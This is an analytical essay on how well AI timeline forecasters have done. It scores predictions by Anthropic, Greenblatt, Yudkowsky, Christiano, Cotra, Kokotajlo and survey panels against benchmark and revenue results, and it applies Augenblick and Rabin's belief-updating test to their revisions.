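Anthropic gave a date without saying clearly how likely it was. In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on its own for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

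In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025, Greenblatt turned this into a claim that could fail. He inferred that powerful AI would be able to

- automate AI research completely, or almost completely
- do nearly all the remote research work at any one company or laboratory, in most scientific fields
- do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

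He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He took Anthropic to mean about a 50% chance and put his own at about 6%.

Greenblatt wanted to check Anthropic's prediction before 2027, but Anthropic had given few intermediate predictions. He therefore compressed the AI 2027 scenario's timeline to about 60% of its length, which gave a schedule on which powerful AI arrives in March 2027.

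| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks inside the company that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day of an engineer's work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does the engineering | All, or nearly all |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than this schedule, so December 2026 would look roughly like the schedule's March 2026. If AI had kept to the schedule through June, he would have raised his probability from 6% to about 15%.

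In early December 2026, task lengths fall between Greenblatt's expectation and the schedule. The best models complete tasks about a work week long on METR's benchmark. Greenblatt assumed the figure for work inside an AI company was half that, or about 20 hours, which is past the March entry but well short of the June entry.

The speed-up is harder to judge. Anthropic's staff reported in April that AI made them four times faster at coding, which was ahead of the schedule, but such reports have been unreliable. METR estimated in November that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had thought that even making engineers ten times faster might speed up overall progress by only that much. If he was right, the engineering speed-up had already passed the schedule's September entry. AI may instead be helping with more than engineering, or METR's estimate may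 be too high.

None of Greenblatt's three criteria has clearly been met. AI has proved famous unsolved theorems, which was part of Amodei's description, but people still direct the research at Anthropic. The "late 2026" part of the prediction has almost passed, while Greenblatt's deadline is seven months away. Most of the methods Lifland and colleagues used in November put the Superhuman AI Researcher, which Greenblatt considers less capable than powerful AI, in the second half of 2027 or 2028. If those estimates are right, Anthropic's date will have been too early, but perhaps by only a year or so.

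Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction a 6% chance of coming true. If the prediction is read as a 50% forecast, a failure would favour Greenblatt's estimate by about 1.9 to 1 (0.94/0.50), and a success would favour the 50% forecast by about 8 to 1 (0.50/0.06). But Anthropic also wrote that powerful AI "could emerge" by the predicted date, which might mean only 25%. A failure would then favour Greenblatt by only 1.25 to 1 (0.94/0.75), so the vague wording makes it harder to learn from the result.

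One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* guessed that the date was an outdated company position that Anthropic would update or quietly drop. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be more capable than everyone in "only 1–2 years". That range ends in January 2028, later than Anthropic's original date of early 2027.

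Amodei has also made shorter-term predictions. In March 2025 he said AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, but Greenblatt judged that this hadn't happened. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote 80% of the company's code. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January, Amodei repeated a prediction that AI would replace the work of software engineers within a year. With weeks left, that looks very unlikely, since Google said in October that people still had to steer or contribute to most of its code changes.

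### What outsiders can check without a date

Yudkowsky declined to give a year, but people can still test his claims. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judged that Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late. This counts only modestly in Yudkowsky's favour, because AGI hasn't arrived, so the evidence is mostly faster progress and other forecasters' changed opinions, and because "well before 2050" would cover both 2027 and 2040.

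In 2017 he also predicted that no sign would convince everyone that AGI was near, and that shortly before it arrived, heads of major AI research groups would still be publishing articles against worrying about human extinction. The first prediction has held up so far, since informed forecasters still disagree by decades. The second looks poor, because Amodei now publishes long essays about AI's catastrophic risks.

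Yudkowsky had also imagined sceptics pointing out, in the last years or months before AGI, that AI couldn't hold a sensible conversation. Language models became able to do so years ago. He called the scenario an invented illustration, so this shouldn't count heavily against him.

His remarks about methods are easier to check. In 2021 he didn't expect mixture of experts to succeed as a design, which divides a network into parts and uses only some of them for each input. DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both use it. He also suspected that GPT's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected GPT-4 to reach. Nobody has tested this exactly, because companies changed the training methods as they scaled up.

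Yudkowsky thinks people who are confident about distant dates should be able to make nearer predictions. At a conference before the 2017 essay, he asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named scoring 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, a new result on the schemas had reached about 70%.

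Greenblatt similarly asked Anthropic for milestones before 2027. Yudkowsky can meet such a request without naming a year for AGI, as he did when he bet Paul Christiano on how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

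## Scoring forecasters on their near-term predictions

Nobody can yet score researchers' current AGI dates, because AGI hasn't arrived and most of the dates are still ahead. But many of these researchers also predicted how AI would do on particular tests by 2025 or 2026, or how much AI companies would earn, and many of those predictions have resolved. Comparing them with the results shows who has judged the pace of AI well so far, though it is less clear whether it also shows whose AGI date to trust.

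### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano is small enough to score by hand. In November 2021 they disagreed about how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would do it by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

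Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Scores are measured in bits, and those closer to zero are better.

| Outcome | Yudkowsky's score | Christiano's score | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | −2.64 | −3.64 | Yudkowsky, by 1 bit |
| AI doesn't win gold | −0.25 | −0.12 | Christiano, by 0.13 bits |

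A lead of one bit means Yudkowsky assigned the result twice the probability that Christiano did. The rule also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If Christiano had believed 8% but announced 16%, he would have expected to lose 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits.

AI won gold at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, like the human contestants, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that he had lost his bet.

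Christiano had written beforehand that a loss might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, but by less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problem. AI did win gold without solving it. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), every model failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest. By 2023 Christiano was already giving a 40% chance that AI able to build a Dyson sphere would exist by 2040, so other evidence had apparently moved him at least that far before AI won gold.

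One bit is a small lead. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, he could expect to gain only 0.05 bits from a question like this (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13). To build a lead of 20 to 1 (4.3 bits), he would need nearly 90 such questions, all independent. A reader objected that even a win should raise anyone's trust in Yudkowsky by only about 5%, since neither man had put much work into the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

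### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a project that explains AI to the public, invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% of them claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

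The last column below covers the forecasters who also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the result. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges should have contained it.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
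| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median from those who answered afterwards was around 10% too high.

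The forecasters did worst on revenue, which grew almost fivefold when many of them expected it to double or triple. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but this explains only part of the error. The true total by December was about $6.4 billion, and tripling that gives $19.2 billion, still far below the result. Most of the forecasters expected extraordinary progress, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

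Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores. On a scale where individual results ran from about −6 to 2, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time, so the survey is not good evidence that either group forecasts better.

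Individual rankings don't favour one side much either. Cotra came third. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of its staff among 413 ranked forecasters, with Jonas Vollmer 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo was eighth among the 138 who answered before o3 appeared. Lifland kept his result anonymous because he had chosen the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved.

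The same post suggests that the world is "naively" on track for human-level AI in 2030, since that was the forecasters' median date and they were about right on benchmarks. But the forecasters who expected it later were just as right about the benchmarks, so the argument supports their dates equally well.

AI Digest's next survey closed on 25 January 2026 and covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI developers. Nobody can score it fully until the year is over. One question is how quickly METR's time horizons will be doubling as of 31 December, and Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* lets people trade on the answer with play money. In one snapshot, traders gave a 53% chance that the doubling time would be less than four months. At the pace reported in November, about 3.6 months, the outcome they favored would be correct.

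### Experts who expected slower progress

A much broader group of forecasters did worse on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, some superforecasters and the rest experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

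| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the ratios gives the experts a lead of about 65 to 1, or six bits. But that treats the four results as independent, when much the same advance in language models produced all of them. If they amount to one piece of evidence, the lead is closer to 3 to 1. Even so, the experts did not do well, since they gave each result less than a 50% chance. Lifland and other forecasters also misjudged MATH and MMLU in 2021.

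The groups' overall accuracy was almost identical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses all 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI. Both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the groups' underestimates of AI progress didn't reflect a general slowness to believe in new technology.

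Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two very simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a good deal, but the median still didn't outperform the extended trend.

In a more recent comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored several groups and himself on the 18 months to October. Superforecasters and the general public were the slowest, and AI experts were somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months takes six to 18 months. Amodei's promise that AI would write 90% of code fits that only loosely, since after 16 months Claude was still writing 80% even inside Anthropic.

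Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel in August 2025. He was more bullish than most of the panel, predicting that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

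He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about gains in benchmark scores in percentage points, although early progress tends to be proportional. An AI whose score has doubled from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20%, rather than rise only to 12%.

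"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is a bit strong. AI Digest's volunteers predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 and were right to within a point. Eight months after they made that forecast, Todd predicted a lower score for the end of 2026. He also looks likely to have been too high on one question, since he expected the leading AI companies to be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. Superforecasters predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already passed $100 billion by July.

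The worst miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. A researcher who gave the median date could still have thought this possible. With a constant yearly chance, 50% by 2054 implies about 4% by September 2026, and Todd himself had given only 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few who expected it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

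In spring 2026, the panel's forecasts still underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that experts expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, while superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, but at the pace METR had recently measured, AI would reach that length around October 2026.

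These forecasters put AGI at 2050. Their near-term record is a reason to move that date earlier, but it isn't enough to determine how far. Someone can underestimate how fast AI will master eight-hour programming tasks and still be right that some occupation will take decades to automate.

### Cotra's ten tasks

Benchmarks leave out most of what people do at work, and Cotra tried to cover some of it. In January 2026, besides making a time-horizon forecast that she soon had to abandon, she chose ten tasks, grouped in pairs, that AI might complete by the end of the year. She gave the easier task in each pair about an 80% chance and the harder one about 20%. This is how Planned Obsolescence listed them on 13 August.

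| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player who has spent 50 hours on Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a children's party for 20 | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
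| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a very good ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | The mathematics, yes; the writing, perhaps not |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten milestones by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August it had completed three or four. She judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

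Cotra relied heavily on two AI models to help with the scoring, and they gave different answers about the party. One answered that AI had probably organised one somewhere without anybody writing about it. Cotra sided with the other, which required evidence. She had no doubt that AI had not organised a wedding, because people would pay for such a service and she would have heard of it.

She didn't automatically raise her probability that AI would soon take over AI research. She had picked these tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks like that also tend to be easier for AI. The results support her caution, since AI was furthest ahead in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, and hadn't come close to planning a wedding, which takes months of dealing with caterers and guests.

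### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) identifies 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judges 19 of them right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (The evaluation's own totals contain an addition error.) The share judged right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

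The grader gave two points for a correct prediction and one for a partly correct one. Kokotajlo averaged 1.34. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov got 0.82 in an earlier exercise, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average. The grader spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

Some of Kokotajlo's correct predictions were specific. He wrote that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the grader counted among his most impressive predictions. For 2025, he wrote that simply making models bigger would no longer be exciting and that developers would make them run for longer before answering, which is a fair description of reasoning models.

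Kokotajlo discussed his failed predictions with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected new chip factories to end the shortage of AI chips in 2024, but most were late. He had expected AI propaganda to split the internet into political camps, each with its own technology, and thinks he was "probably just wrong" about this. He had also expected companies to train AI agents on video games, and assistants to play games with their users, but he hadn't worked out how expensive it is for a model to process video or how little extra revenue that would bring in.

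Other events happened sooner than the story predicted. Astral Codex Ten notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and that AI was beating people at the board game Diplomacy by late 2022, not 2025. The grader found the technical predictions generally better than the social ones.

Collier asked how much this record should make her trust AI 2027. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," Kokotajlo said. The earlier story covered the steps from models that predict text to chatbots and then agents. AI 2027 covers fewer years but more technological changes, including an intelligence explosion, and nobody has a track record of predicting those.

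### AI 2027 at three quarters speed

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027 themselves. For each numerical prediction, they calculated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. At a pace of 50%, one year of the scenario takes two years in reality. In February 2026 they estimated the pace at about 65%. By August, with more data, they had raised the estimate to 70% to 90%.

Dividing the number of months between the scenario's publication in April 2025 and an event in the story by the pace gives the number of months after publication when the event would happen. In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which runs from 21 to 33 months after publication.

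| Pace | The scenario's January 2027 arrives in | The end of its 2027 arrives in |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The calculation assumes a constant pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't expect. In February they thought companies would soon add computing power and staff more slowly. Allowing for that moved their 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

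The pace depends on how the authors average the predictions. The 65% figure gives each category equal weight. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power, and the authors didn't want those to dominate. Part of the rise by August may come from the choice of predictions, because by then the authors had dropped some older ones, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

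They clearly missed on one of those, predicting that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, when the best result was 74.5%. They also admit that the leading American companies are much closer together than the three to nine months they imagined, and that OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. By August they had added that China hadn't combined its AI companies into one effort, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026. They said their biggest error was about public concern over AI. Revenue, however, exceeded the scenario's forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

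The strangest result is for the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, where the February grading found a pace of only 17%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, which meant the scenario had started from too high a number. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate for Anthropic to mean that the same speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The speed-up isn't yet a good basis for predicting a date, since it can go from far behind the scenario to well ahead in nine months, partly because people keep revising their estimates of it.

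Progress slower than the AI 2027 scenario doesn't mean that Kokotajlo's median was too early. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, which becomes October 2027 at 75% of the pace. That is still earlier than his median for the milestone when he published the scenario, which was 2028.

### From near-term scores to AGI dates

According to Epoch AI, the crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil is that Erdil considers benchmark scores a poorer guide to how close AGI is than Lifland does. They largely agree about how fast those scores will rise. If both give a 90% chance that AI will pass some programming test next year, they will get the same forecasting score whatever happens, and the result won't help determine whose AGI date is better.

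In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, discuss AI with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who wrote AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a perfect score on a programming test would show that AI can replace programmers. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that the gap between test scores and usefulness is important, but expect AI to close it far sooner.

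Kokotajlo has acknowledged that Cotra and Christiano also foresaw the progress of the early 2020s, when both had timelines of around 30 years. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the most and least accurate forecasters in its tournament and found no significant relationship between their near-term accuracy and how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100. That study compared views about risk rather than AGI dates, but in both cases near-term accuracy did not show which long-term forecast to trust.

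A question is useful when the two sides answer it very differently. The Forecasting Research Institute once brought together 22 people to look for such questions, choosing ones that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. The group worried about AI gave a 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

One good measure for scoring AGI forecasts is the length of the tasks that AI completes in ordinary work at AI companies. If benchmarks are a good guide, that length should grow about as fast as METR's time horizons. Naam found that it grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October 2026, which favours Erdil's side. Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue favours shorter timelines, because customers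 have been paying for AI as though it were becoming useful faster than either group expected.

Another candidate is whether research keeps accelerating. If Kokotajlo's chance of an intelligence explosion within three years is roughly 50% and Erdil's is roughly 15%, Kokotajlo would outscore Erdil by 1.7 bits if it happened, and Erdil would outscore Kokotajlo by 0.8 bits if it didn't. Either result would provide much more evidence than the average Olympiad bet, but we couldn't confirm that it hadn't happened until late 2029.

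Economic growth would separate Erdil and Kokotajlo even more clearly, but even later. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median for American growth above 5% a year as about 2055 to 2060. Only high growth before then would count against him, and ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't count against Kokotajlo, who wrote in 2021 that AI wouldn't be adding to GDP by now. Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same problem when they discussed betting on whether the world economy would double within four years before AI ended the world. Christiano couldn't find terms that would let Yudkowsky win much before 2045 while people were still alive to pay him.

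The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so the experts would be ahead by 3.2 bits if he has, and the superforecasters by about 0.12 bits if he hasn't.

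## Which patterns of revision followed the evidence

The questions that would best show whether short or long AGI timelines are right won't be resolved for years, but anyone can already compare a forecaster's successive forecasts. A careful forecaster's probabilities have to move in certain ways on average, whether or not AGI comes soon, so a record of revisions can reveal some mistakes before those questions are resolved.

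### Why the next revision should be unpredictable

If a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 but expects to say 30% once next year's models are out, they should say 30% now. A good forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might give next year, weighted by how likely each one is.

A forecast's expected change can be zero even if a rise and a fall are not equally likely. A forecaster at 20% might have an 80% chance of falling to 15% and a 20% chance of rising to 40%, which average to 20%. Several small drops in a row would then be normal. A run in one direction is more suspicious when each move was equally likely to go either way, because five such moves have only a 1 in 16 chance of all going the same way.

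The usual explanation for a long run of revisions in the same direction is under-reaction. Someone who moves their estimate only a third of the way to what the evidence supports will have to keep moving it in that direction later, even if nothing new happens.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date, and most public AGI forecasts are medians. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that AGI comes in 2030 and a 60% chance that it comes in 2070, and will learn next year which it is. The median is 2070 today and next year will either stay there or drop to 2030, so the forecaster can predict the direction of any change without having made a mistake. The rule still holds for their probability of AGI by 2030, which has a 40% chance of rising to 100% and a 60% chance of falling to zero, so its expected value next year is 40%, the same as today.

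### Augenblick and Rabin's test

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this rule into a test that anyone can apply to a series of probabilities for one event. It uses two quantities:

- movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in the probability *p*
- uncertainty, which is *p*(1 − *p*), and is 0.25 at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain

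Over any period, the expected movement in a good forecaster's estimates equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and tracks the chance that both come up heads.

| Tosses | Chance of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
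| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875. The uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, and always ends at zero.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability changes from *p* to *q*, then

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

Since *q* equals *p* on average, the right-hand side averages to zero. A forecaster who keeps making large changes without becoming more certain will usually show too much movement. The test can't detect a mistake in any move that starts from 50%, because when *p* is 50% the right-hand side is zero whatever *q* is.

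One forecaster's record on one question rarely proves anything. Augenblick and Rabin show that for someone who starts at 50%, total movement above 2.69 is enough to reject good updating at the usual 95% level. There is no equivalent limit for too little movement. In their example, a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one slightly raises his chance of winning, so if he wins, an observer who updated correctly will show very little total movement. AGI forecasts have the same structure, because each year without AGI slightly lowers the chance that it arrives by a given date. For testing many forecasts together, Augenblick and Rabin recommend total movement of at least 3.

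In a test of more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others.

### How accurate forecasters revise

The best evidence on which habits are associated with accuracy comes from the same tournament, which the US intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 forecasters who worked alone and could change their answers at any time. The 481 questions covered world politics and typically stayed open for about three months.

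The researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves. They measured how the person revised on one half and how accurate they were on the other, then repeated this with 50 different splits. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which here runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

| Typical revisions | Average Brier score |
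|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

Frequent revisions and small revisions seem to help for different reasons. People who revised often started out no more accurate than others but ended up more accurate. People who made small revisions were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct. People who often resubmitted an unchanged forecast were slightly less accurate than average.

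When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, accuracy fell by up to 4%, so the evidence doesn't support making smaller changes. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions, though the gains would have been very small.

A bad first forecast can produce both this result and the finding that the tournament's forecasters moved too much, although the two seem to contradict each other. A forecaster might give an event a 60% chance when the evidence supports 30%, then drop to 10%, and the event never happens. Their movement is 0.25 and their uncertainty falls by 0.15, which counts as too much movement. Yet their last forecast would have scored better at 5%.

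These habits may not carry over to AGI. Tournament forecasters found out within months whether they were right, but AGI forecasters have had no such feedback on their main question. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, which release data in a few very informative steps. AI progress, with a handful of major models released each year, looks more like a drug trial than the slow drift of an election campaign. Superforecasters, selected for their accuracy in this tournament, later predicted AI benchmark scores less accurately than AI experts did.

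### Greenblatt's three probabilities

Among public AGI forecasts, Ryan Greenblatt's come closest to the series of repeated estimates that this test needs. In August 2025, he gave about a 15% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, down from the 25% he said he had believed in January. In April 2026, he raised it to just under 30% in a post for Redwood Research.

Greenblatt's more exact figure for full automation was about 26%, so the comparable series is 25%, 15%, 26%, with 26% rather than 30% as the last figure. The comparison is still imperfect because the 25% is a recollection from August and he defined full automation more exactly in the last post than in the earlier one.

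The two changes are −0.10 and +0.11, so the movement, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.0100 + 0.0121 = 0.0221. Uncertainty rose by 0.0049, from 0.1875 to 0.1924. Adding this rise to the movement gives an excess of 0.027. Mistakenly using 30% instead of 26% as the final estimate would roughly double the excess, to 0.055.

An excess of 0.027 is far too small to show over-reaction. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, total movement for someone starting at 25% would have to exceed about 2.35. Greenblatt would need some 235 moves between 15% and 25% to reach that. Rounding matters more with numbers this small. If his first two probabilities were really 23% and 17%, the movement would be about half as large.

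His three estimates show that he didn't drift steadily in one direction, and they show roughly how strong he thought the evidence was. If the monthly chance of full automation had been constant, fifteen months without it would have lowered his 25% to 18%. He ended at 26%, so he took what he had learned since January 2025 to favour early automation by about 1.6 to 1. This is the net effect of a shift of about 1.6 to 1 against it up to August and one of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of it afterwards.

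### One large move, a long run and an unchanged date

Cotra, Lifland and Legg published fewer comparable probabilities, so only a rough version of the test is possible for them. Lifland's first two figures are for transformative AI instead of AGI, and his last comes from his mid-2024 median of 2035. In Legg's row, the "human level" AGI he forecast in 2011 is counted as minimal AGI, and "by 2028" is read as "before 2028".

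| Forecaster | Event | Probabilities | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI by 2036 | 15%, 35% | 0.040 | −0.100 | 0.140 |
| Lifland | Transformative AI or AGI by about 2036 | 10%, 20%, 50% | 0.100 | −0.160 | 0.260 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | 25%, 15%, 26% | 0.022 | −0.005 | 0.027 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI by 2028 | 50%, 50%, 65% | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0 |

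The total movement across all four is about 0.18, one sixteenth of the recommended minimum. The forecasters were also reacting to many of the same AI models, so even a larger total would be weaker evidence than it would seem.

Legg's excess is exactly zero, but it would be zero whatever he had said in November 2026, because both of his changes start from 50%. The test therefore can't show whether keeping 2028 until 2025 was good judgment. A more informative result is the estimate that he roughly tripled his odds over those fourteen years, after removing the effect of non-arrival, though this depends on what he originally meant by "human level". Repeating an old forecast was a slightly bad sign in the tournament, but those forecasters repeated themselves within weeks, while Legg's two 50% forecasts were fourteen years apart.

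Cotra and Lifland have the largest excesses, although neither swung back and forth in these figures. Both started well below 50% and moved towards it, so their uncertainty rose. If their later forecasts were closer to the truth, they were initially too confident that AGI was far away.

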